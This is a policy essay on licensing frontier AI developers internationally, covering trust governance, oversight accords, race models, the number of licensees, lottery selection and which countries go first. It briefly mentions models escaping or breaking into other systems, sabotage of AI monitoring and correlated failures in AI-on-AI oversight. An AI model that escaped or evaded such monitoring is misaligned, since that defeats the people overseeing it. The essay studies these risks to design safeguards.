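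The trustees choose their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Zinner reports that they must first notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee under an exemption from Nasdaq's usual independence rules, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The requirement gives the committee no veto, but inspectors would want to know whether the trustees had ever dropped a candidate after notifying it.

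They would also examine who could end or overrule the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust arrangement. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Employees might usefully overrule trustees who had made a bad decision. But they depend on the company's executives for their jobs, so the licensing body should ask for a secret ballot and advance notice of any vote to overrule the trust.

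Lichtenberg calculates that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over the controlling vote. Doing so might make them less interested in profit, but it would also leave them with less to lose from a bad decision. If they cannot reach a majority on how to vote, their 50.1% is divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. Rijo found that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities, and those votes could count for more in such a deadlock.

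Once the founders' share ends, Class A shareholders would elect three directors, and the board would move to staggered three-year terms. A buyer of both Amazon's and Google's present stakes would then have at least 28% of the general vote, but the trust would still elect the majority of the board. Reuters reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. That is a weak safeguard on its own, because the new owner's directors would decide how to balance the company's purpose against its profits.

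Suppliers may also have influence over an applicant. Google sells Anthropic computing capacity, finances it, owns part of it and competes with it. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to take up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent. Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, including the revenue targets tied to some of Google's funding. Zinner cautions that a supplier's contractual rights do not show that it has used them to pressure the company. The licensing body would need the full contracts, and Anthropic could reasonably ask it to keep them confidential.

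Even with the full documents, inspectors could not tell whether the trustees would dismiss a popular chief executive or recognise a dangerous model. The trust has four trustees, with backgrounds in global health, national security, economics and physics, and one vacant position. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety. Inspectors could interview the trustees and read the minutes of past disagreements. They could also use one of their unannounced drills to see how long news of a failed test takes to reach the trust.

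On paper, Anthropic's structure would probably qualify, subject to conditions on vacancies, contracts and changes to the trust. It limits the investors' power over the company more than it limits the founders' power.

### Turning the White House accord into a rule

Companies have already promised some of the checks a licence would require. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

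The companies agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models did not break into other systems. A separate internal team would check that this monitoring worked. An outside auditor would check it again, and an independent committee of the board would receive all the reports and see that the company fixed any problems. A manager who wanted to hide a failure would have to deceive or win over several groups.

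But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, though the text says governments may eventually put the measures into law. Londono considers it a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

Suppose an auditor discovers that one engineer can change a model's training data without anyone else's approval. Under the accord, the auditor tells the board committee, which is supposed to get the problem fixed. If the committee does nothing, the company faces no penalty. If the same rule were a licence condition, the auditor would also have to tell the licensing body, which could set a deadline and refuse to approve the next training run until the company fixed the problem.

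The licensing body would also have to decide who counts as independent. An auditor the company can fire has a reason to be lenient, so the body could assign auditors itself and pay them from a fee that all applicants share. Directors on the safety committee should not owe their seats to the executives they oversee. Anthropic's safety and risk committee looks acceptable in this respect, because the trust fills both members' seats.

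Six American companies signed the accord, but an international licence would have to apply the same rules to Chinese companies and to national laboratories. A laboratory without a board of directors could meet the fourth requirement with an outside committee that had the legal power to stop its work.

### Licensing the developer as well as the model

Ownership, audits and whistleblower protection concern a developer as a whole, whereas most AI rules apply to particular models or uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should focus mainly on the large organisations that build it. The rules might cover a developer once its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers as organisations, partly because their products change quickly.

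Ball and Ramakrishnan object to compute thresholds mainly because the thresholds go out of date, as a licensee's fixed ceiling would. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

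Compute is also hard to count. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier copy, the regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated work. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computing it does for customers might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could settle such questions, but they expect jurisdictions to settle them differently and companies to exploit the differences.

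A regulator that looked only at finished models could miss an employee who leaks a training method or sabotages a system the company uses to monitor its AI. This is a good reason to vet a developer before approving its first training run, especially when there are only a few licensees to supervise.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what regulated companies should have to do, so their proposal is not in itself a case for licensing. Some of the options they consider compatible with their approach are much less demanding than a licence. They also want to keep a role for rules about models. A well-governed developer can still build a dangerous model by mistake, so the licensing body would have to test each model.

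A spending threshold would go out of date too. Suppose training a near-frontier model costs $1 billion in 2035. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds every year and the price of compute stays the same, training an equally capable model would cost about $4 million in 2040. A rule for developers that spend more than $500 million a year might not cover the company that built it. A national laboratory might also hide its spending in a secret budget. The ban on unlicensed training would therefore still have to depend on compute and capability, however carefully the licensing body vetted applicants.

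For those developers, the licence should cover the people in control as well as the organisation. A new majority owner, a change to a trust like Anthropic's or a new contractor at a national laboratory would require fresh approval. Until the licensing body approved the change, the developer could keep serving customers with its approved models but could not train new ones.

This would work for a planned sale. But a government that seized a laboratory in a crisis would probably not ask permission, and it would already have the weights. The licensing body could suspend the licence and tell the other member states, but those states would have to decide how to respond.

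## How many licences to grant, and how to choose among qualified applicants

Suppose five of the eleven applicants in the invented example pass every inspection. The licensing body could license all five, or decide that five is too many and turn away developers who have done nothing wrong. Each extra licensee adds another place from which weights could leak or a model could escape, but also another team that might notice a flaw the others missed.

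### More licensees, more chances of an accident

If each of *n* licensees independently has a chance *p* of suffering a theft or serious accident in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Licensees | One year, *p* = 5% | Five years, *p* = 5% | One year, *p* = 1% | Five years, *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 54% | 3% | 14% |
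| 5 | 23% | 72% | 5% | 22% |
| 8 | 34% | 87% | 8% | 33% |

Both values of *p* are assumptions, since nobody has the data to measure *p*. But the table shows that a strict entry standard can reduce risk more than limiting the number of licensees. Eight licensees with a 1% annual risk each are less likely, taken together, to cause an event in a given year than two with a 5% risk each, whose combined chance is 10%.

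The formula also assumes that one licensee's troubles are unrelated to another's, which is unlikely if they share suppliers. In April 2026, Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. According to unconfirmed reports, the breach may have exposed information about several customers' secret projects (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

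Suppose five licensees depend on one supplier, which has a 2% chance each year of a breach that lets thieves steal the weights of all five. Each licensee also has weaknesses of its own, which bring its total risk of theft to 5% a year. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 16%, lower than the 23% in the table, because thefts tend to happen together. But the chance that all five lose their weights in the same year is at least 2%, compared with about one in three million if the thefts were independent.

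A training method with a hidden flaw could have the same effect, since every model trained with it might fail in the same situation. The licensing body should therefore ask each applicant to list its suppliers and training methods, and compare the lists before deciding how many licences to grant.

### How competition changes the risk

So far *p* has not depended on the number of licensees, but competition could raise it. In the classic model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

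In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster when the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win anyway, so each loses less by taking a risk.

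If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1 (complete safety), so weaker teams take more risk. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. It therefore takes fewer precautions when its lead is narrow.

Here is the chance of disaster when *e* = 1 and μ = 2, meaning skill can affect the score twice as much as dropping every precaution.

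| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 8 | 75% | 78% | 78% |

These results depend on the chosen inputs and are not forecasts. Other inputs can reverse the effect of adding teams. With *e* = 0.5, μ = 5 and teams that know only their own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

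The finding that it is dangerous for developers to know each other's capabilities is less secure. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their precautions once, and the slightest lead wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models races in which the leader is less certain to win. Rivals may then compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or cut corners if they learn that they are close. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder in this model, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts.

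A licensing body could avoid much of this dilemma by inspecting every licensee's unreleased models and enforcing the ceiling itself, without telling licensees how close their rivals are. It could not count on licensees to hold back voluntarily, because a ceiling is meant to keep the danger low, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms always race when the danger is low.

### What a common ceiling changes

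A capability ceiling makes the race less dangerous by making winning less valuable. In Armstrong's model, the winner gets the first powerful AI, whereas a licensee that finished first would get an AI no more capable than one the project already had, and its rivals could soon match it. This amounts to a lower *e* in Armstrong's model. If losers kept 90% of what the winner gained (*e* = 0.1), the risk with five teams would fall from 60% to zero when no team knew any team's capability, from 67% to 3% when each team knew only its own, and from 67% to 12% when every team knew every team's capability.

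But licensees would still compete to reach the ceiling on training compute first and sign up customers. They would also look for ways around it, such as having models do more computation when they answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes companies turning to this method as larger training runs began to produce disappointing results, and the ceiling would give licensees a similar reason to use it. Each time the licensing body raised the ceiling, this competition would start again.

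This makes a limit on speed valuable as well. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. With three laboratories, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. The chance is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four or five. If all three laboratories in the first case follow a common rule on how much compute goes to capability research, the chance drops to 6%. If only one of them slows to the same level, it achieves only about a quarter of that reduction.

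When Gan starts from a 25% chance instead, the common rule lowers it to 4%. The exact numbers are not very reliable, and near-frontier systems would be less dangerous than the ones in the model. Still, slowing every laboratory lowers the chance much more than removing one does, so the licensing body should not rely on a small *n* to prevent a race.

If the first tier is small, tightly limiting its resources could even be harmful. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that as the number of firms grows, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway. Below that number, extra resources can make each firm safer. Dziuda suggests in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms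 to favor speed over safety* that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support them. For licensees, this could mean not counting compute used for safety research toward the limit.

Experiments offer only modest support for these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more but increased the chance that the winner would lose everything. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no clear difference to players' choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, players took more risks after a rival had taken risks, and players who were behind tended to take more risks than those ahead.

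Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play a similar game with three to five companies. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but had trouble keeping track of the game, so the results are weak evidence about how companies would behave.

### What extra licensees add

Extra licensees help to find flaws only if they do not all miss the same ones. If each has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 66% with three independent licensees and 83% with five. But licensees will probably use AI for much of the searching, and AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

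*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that similar AI agents can be ineffective at overseeing each other.

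An old software engineering technique for catching mistakes is to have several teams write the same program and take the majority answer. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tried this with 48 AI-written programs. They failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent, though majority voting still helped. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), groups of three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement that independence would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. If licensees' checks fell short by the same proportion, three licensees would find the flaw 45% of the time instead of 66%, and five would find it 53% instead of 83%.

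*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies with similar technology are more likely to release it too early when there is an advantage to being first. This is a reason to choose licensees that differ from each other. The paper also finds that companies may hold back to learn from their rivals' experience, so some qualified developers might prefer to wait for the general opening.

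Having several licensees also makes it easier to punish one. If hospitals and banks depended on a single licensee, the licensing body might not dare to suspend it. If there were four licensees of equal size and one was suspended, the other three could take over its customers by each serving a third more.

Three or four licences therefore seem a sensible start. With two, suspending one would leave the other with a monopoly outside the project. Going from five to eight would add 11 percentage points to the yearly chance of an event if *p* is 5%, and the extra licensees would find few new flaws if they worked like the others. A much lower *p* would justify more licences.

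### Ways to choose

If more applicants qualify than there are places, the licensing body has to choose among developers it considers safe. The method it uses will affect how developers behave for years before they apply.

| Method | What it rewards | How applicants could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | High inspection scores | Design systems around the scoring, or lobby over how much each item counts |
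| Auction | Money and expected profits | Agree not to bid against each other, or overbid and recover the cost by neglecting safety |
| Lottery | Meeting the standard | Enter several related companies, or win a licence only to sell it |
| First come, first served | Speed and early information | File a hasty application to hold a place, or get advance notice from an official |
| No fixed number | Meeting the standard | Press for a weaker standard |

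First come, first served is the worst of these methods, because applicants would race to qualify and rush the security work that the licence is supposed to guarantee. An auction would raise public money, but it would add to the commercial pressure on the winners. A company that paid $3 billion for a five-year licence would need $600 million a year in profit to recover its bid. National laboratories could bid with taxpayers' money, so the price would be a poor guide to who could use the licence best.

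Ranking applicants by safety score identifies the safest developers when the differences between them are large. Among applicants that have all passed, the differences may be too small to measure. If two teams of inspectors can score the same laboratory ten points apart, a two-point lead is too small to show which applicant is safer, but it could still decide who gets a licence worth billions.

A lottery avoids this false precision and gives officials fewer chances to do favours. But it gives applicants no reason to do better than the minimum, so the minimum has to be high. It can also attract speculators who enter in order to sell what they win, as many did when the US Federal Communications Commission gave out mobile phone licences by lottery in the 1980s. The rule that any change of control needs fresh approval would discourage that. Related companies should count as one applicant.

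If the number of licences is not fixed, no qualified developer has to lose, and applicants have less reason to hide safety findings from each other. But if all eleven qualified and *p*, the annual chance of an event at each developer, were 5%, the chance of at least one event would be 43% a year. The licensing body could instead set a limit on total risk and grant as many licences as that limit allows. With a limit of 10% a year, it could grant two licences at *p* = 5%, five at 2% and ten at 1%. Applicants would then gain by helping each other improve. However, inspectors cannot measure *p* closely enough to tell 1% from 5%, so this method would work only as a rough guide.

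It would probably be best to set a demanding pass mark, then hold a lottery among those who pass that rules out groups of licensees with too much in common. If one applicant is safer than the rest by more than inspectors' scores usually vary, it could get a place without entering the draw.

### The contractor's head start

One applicant may have an advantage that inspection scores don't measure. If the project hired an existing AI company to build its models, as MacAskill proposes, that company would have no five-year gap in its frontier experience. It would also have inside knowledge of the reference model, and it might have helped design the tests that applicants must pass.

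In Gan's model, a laboratory one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with a third if all three are level. Gan chose the inputs to fit an assumed race, so the figure is illustrative. A lead could increase or reduce safety. A large lead makes the winner more careful in Armstrong's model, but the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment took more risks when they had fallen behind.

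The project could bar its contractors from applying for the first tier. This would be simple and remove their temptation to steer the project's work towards a future licence. But it would exclude the people with the most experience of containing dangerous models, and good companies might refuse the contract or charge much more for it. A milder rule would let contractors apply but make them wait to start until a year after the other licensees.

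Another remedy is to share what the contractor learned. In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead, and all slow to the pace set by the common rule. Any delay in publishing restores part of the head start. But full publication would help secret developers, and it might lead every licensee to copy the contractor's methods, including their flaws.

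The project could avoid some of this by giving qualified applicants, under secrecy rules, the same security manuals, incident reports and basic training course a year before the decision. The contractor would keep its practical experience, but it could no longer benefit from knowing what the tests contain. Its employees should not help write or mark the tests. The contract should include these terms from the beginning, because a company that has already built the project's models will be in a strong position to resist new conditions.

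### Choosing among five applicants

In the invented example, the licensing body decides to grant three licences at first and a fourth once each of the three licensees has completed a training run. Five applicants have scored above the pass mark of 80, and repeat inspections of the same applicant can give scores ten points apart. The bids are what each applicant would have offered in an auction.

| Applicant | Background | Score | Bid | Order of application |
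|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | Company that built the project's models | 92 | $4 billion | 1st |
| Borealis | Company that shares Aster's data centre and methods | 90 | $5 billion | 2nd |
| Elm | Company with its own data centre, using Aster's methods | 88 | $3 billion | 3rd |
| Dune | Company with its own data centre and methods | 87 | $2 billion | 4th |
| Cobalt | National laboratory with its own data centre and methods | 84 | $1 billion | 5th |

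Aster, Borealis and Elm would be chosen whether licences were awarded by ranking, by auction or in order of application. One break-in could expose two of them, and a flaw in Aster's methods could affect all three. Licensing all five qualified applicants would add variety, but it would also give intruders more targets.

The scores are too close to separate the applicants, so the licensing body holds a lottery. Of the ten possible groups of three, it removes the three that contain both Aster and Borealis, then draws one of the remaining seven. Aster and Borealis each have a 43% chance of a licence, and the other three applicants have 71% each. All seven groups include Dune or Cobalt, so at least one licensee will use different methods. Borealis could have improved its chances by moving to another data centre before the draw, and the licensing body should welcome that kind of gaming.

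Suppose the draw selects Borealis, Cobalt and Elm. Aster may reasonably complain that it lost to chance despite having the highest score and the most experience. It can still compete with Dune for the fourth licence if it first moves out of the shared data centre. The delay before the fourth licence gives inspectors practice but little evidence about safety, because three training runs without an accident rule out, at 95% confidence, only accident rates above 63% per run. The draw also takes no account of where the applicants are based. If Borealis, Cobalt and Elm were all American, China would be unlikely to accept the result.

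## Which countries' developers go first

Suppose that Aster and Borealis are American, Elm is Japanese, Dune is Chinese and Cobalt belongs to the Indian government. The draw that picked Borealis, Cobalt and Elm would license developers from the United States, India and Japan but none from China, although Dune scored higher than Cobalt. Even if Chinese officials agreed that the lottery was fair, they would have to explain at home why an Indian laboratory may train models that China's best company may not.

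The licensing body can't ignore such complaints, because it depends on governments to enforce its rules. A government that resents the order of entry can leave the treaty, or stay in and ignore a secret project. The licensing body could give the first licences to the project's founding members and their allies, to developers from any country that meets published criteria, to rival powers in matched pairs, or to one developer per region. The table shows each country's chance of a licence under these four orders, keeping the rule that Aster and Borealis cannot both get one.

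| Order of entry | First licensees | US | China | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and allies | Elm, and either Aster or Borealis | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Published criteria, if all four countries meet them | Any of the seven permitted groups of three | 86% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Matched pairs | Dune, either Aster or Borealis, and either Cobalt or Elm | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
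| Regional balance | Either Aster or Borealis, and one of Cobalt, Dune and Elm | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Two of the orders leave the third place empty. Favouring founders and allies also leaves every licensee using Aster's methods.

### Founding members and allies

The founding countries will have paid for the project, and many of them already trust each other with secrets. MacAskill's nine founding members include the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The founders would readily accept licensing their own developers first, and inspections among them would be fairly easy to arrange.

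In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield explains how allies could enforce their rules on other countries through a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members would refuse to export large quantities of the newest AI chips to any country that did not comply with an international AI agency's safeguards. Belfield thinks a small group of countries could run the agreement, because the essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers could not rely on stockpiles for long, since each generation of chips soon goes out of date.

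The allied project in Belfield's paper would buy the newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively. After using them for a frontier model, it could pass them on to licensed companies and public agencies in member countries and move on to the next generation. Private developers could still train models below the frontier. This arrangement resembles a first tier, but chip supply would limit the size of training runs instead of a legal ban.

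Belfield considers the risk of espionage too high to admit China to the project, and expects the agency, like the project, to consist of American allies. The allies could reassure China by sharing redacted safety tests and allowing some verification, as in nuclear arms control. Belfield concedes that the chip agreement might look like an unfair division of the world, and that importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. Belfield replies that American controls already cut China off from chips, and that the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. That is a fair reply about chips, but China would still have no way into the project.

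By 2035, China may be able to reach the licensees' computing ceiling without a licence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in October 2025 China had AI computing power equivalent to 231,000 H100 chips, against 1,079,000 for the United States. If China could run all of those chips together at full capacity, they would perform 10^27 operations, the ceiling in the example, in less than two months. Withholding new chips would therefore not keep China below that ceiling, though it might keep China from the frontier.

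Some of America's friends would object too. Abecassis and colleagues write on behalf of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent but too little money and computing power to stay at the frontier alone. A bridge power that relies on American or Chinese models risks losing its data or having its service cut off. If it avoids those models, its economy and armed forces may fall behind. The blueprint proposes a partnership to build frontier models in a few shared facilities. Founding members would run it, and other countries could join more loosely as research partners.

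Abecassis and colleagues expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, which is a good reason to share the cost. They are more optimistic about talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes emigrants who may not want to go home.

The partnership would also depend on American chips. The G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s between them, enough for 10^27 operations in about five months, and would need many more to keep up. Washington could refuse to supply them, but the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could respond by withholding equipment and parts that American chip companies need. Belfield thinks allies would much prefer to join an American project, but their control of these resources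 gives them some leverage over its terms, in his view.

Under a monopoly treaty, a bridge-power project would be illegal unless it had a licence. France, home of the AI company Mistral, and India are not on MacAskill's list of founders. If the first licences went only to founders, they and other countries left out would have a strong reason to stay out of the treaty and build AI together.

### Any country that meets published criteria

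*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards and audit whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres. Companies would therefore not have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors. A country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf.

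Civil aviation already works much like this. A UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. The agency cannot ground a plane, but the United States can bar a country's airlines if its supervision falls short, and China and the European Union have related policies. Countries that want access to those markets have to meet at least some of the standards.

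For AI, certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop sending those countries chips. In the strongest version of the proposal, a country must write these bans into its own law to get a certificate. A government that kept trading with a country that cheated would risk its own certificate, so it would have less reason to leave the punishment to others, as members of most agreements are tempted to do. The punishment would go ahead unless several governments worked together to stop it.

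This works less well if the country that cheats has a very large economy. Suppose China lost its certificate in 2036. Japan would have to either lose its own certificate or stop importing Chinese products made with Chinese AI, which by then might be most Chinese products. If Japan chose to keep trading, South Korea would face the same decision about Japan. Trager and colleagues recognise that the departure of a few key markets, or even one, could start a cascade that weakened or ended the agreement.

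An audit could certify countries, and only developers in certified countries could apply for the first tier. The licensing body would then vet the developers themselves. India would probably support this, since it would know what it had to do to qualify. The United States would lose the advantage of being a founder and would want something in return. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Countries that failed the audit would be the most likely to build in secret, but other governments would at least know which ones to watch.

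Certification works poorly for national laboratories. The proposal covers only civilian AI, not systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. The Indian government would both own and regulate Cobalt, so a certificate for India's regulator would be weak evidence that Cobalt was safe. The licensing body would have to inspect the laboratory directly.

### The American attempt to sort the world

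In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups for exports of AI technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for favoured buyers, and also covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS set its limits in units of chip performance, which the table converts into H100s.

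| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Mostly without a licence, after certifying that they would follow the rules |
| Middle group | Nearly all other countries, including India | About 50,000 H100s per country up to the end of 2027, or twice that if the government gave security assurances |
| Restricted | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China | Applications normally refused |

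A country had to pass two tests to count as a partner. It needed measures to stop advanced technology from reaching the wrong buyers, and an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use AI in the common interests of the United States and its allies. An auditor could check the first but could not objectively settle the second, because it depended on how the US government saw the country. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of partners.

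BIS also vetted companies, which makes the rule the closest precedent for a first tier. A company based in a partner country could apply to become a "universal" validated end user, which would let it build data centres in most of the world. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one non-partner country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

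Companies from the middle group could apply for "national" status. Their allowance in each country would rise from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027, more than six times the standard allowance for the whole country. BIS chose these numbers to keep the companies' clusters about 12 months behind the world's largest. This works like the fixed lag considered earlier for licensees, but it applies to chips.

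None of this was tested. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), the rule's list of countries, shows that no government had qualified for the higher allowance by 24 January, but the rule had been in force for only eleven days. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on American companies and the harm done to relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

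According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations in May 2026, but officials mostly did not enforce it. They still required licences for companies headquartered in the restricted group, wherever those companies operated.

Later in 2026, the United States made a separate arrangement that gave the United Arab Emirates a favoured export status, although the country belongs to none of the four main export control regimes, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. The United States vets particular parties there rather than trusting the whole country, as it does with most others that hold the status.

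The government never enforced the three groups, so they are weak evidence about whether tiers keep technology secure. They are better evidence about the politics of tiers, because one country wrote the list alone, its next government abandoned it within four months, and a rich country left off the list then negotiated better terms. A licensing body that wanted its criteria to last would need to put them in the treaty, where no single member could rewrite them.

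### India and the nuclear suppliers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has lasted much longer. Exporting countries founded it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members agree on the conditions that buyers of nuclear technology must meet, and they decide by consensus.

In 2011, the NSG adopted criteria for its most sensitive exports, the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel. Among other things, a buyer must belong to the NPT, comply with its safeguards obligations and accept extensive IAEA inspections. Suppliers should also try to provide enrichment plants that the buyer can operate but not copy.

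Outsiders can check most of these criteria, so they are clearer than the Diffusion Rule's. But India could not meet them without giving up its nuclear weapons, because the NPT recognises only countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. If the licensing body accepted only countries that had founded the project, or whose companies had trained a frontier model before the ban, later applicants would be worse off than India, because they could do nothing to qualify.

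In 2008, under strong American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the usual condition that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and to maintain its pause in testing, and could then buy reactors and fuel. The 2011 criteria contained no such exception for enrichment technology.

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2016 and is still not a member. Admission requires every member's consent, and China has objected to admitting a country outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). China has supplied more reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT, arguing that an agreement made before China joined the NSG in 2004 covers them. Other members have disputed this but have no way to stop it.

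The exemption brought India partly into the system and probably improved inspections of its civilian facilities. It also made it harder to tell other countries that the rules applied to everyone. If the licensing body bent its criteria for one powerful applicant, it could expect the same difficulty. If certification required consensus, China and India could exclude each other indefinitely. A two-thirds vote would be safer, provided that no country held more than a third of the votes.

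### Could China qualify?

China's leaders have promised to regulate AI safety. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee it. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should speed up its AI laws and set up systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. These statements are encouraging, but a certifier would need to see the finished law and how officials applied it to companies they favoured.

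Chinese regulators answer to the government and the Party, so China would fail any certification that required an independent regulator, however well its regulators worked. Local officials may be a greater problem, because a successful AI company brings their city investment and prestige. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions to protect their industries, and the central government had to send its own inspectors.

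China's civil nuclear industry offers a better model. Its safety regulator is not independent of the government either, but it has technical expertise, and IAEA inspectors visit some of the country's facilities. Certifiers could ask whether an AI regulator finds serious faults, makes companies fix them and lets foreign inspectors check the results. They would also need access to local records and permission to visit data centres at short notice.

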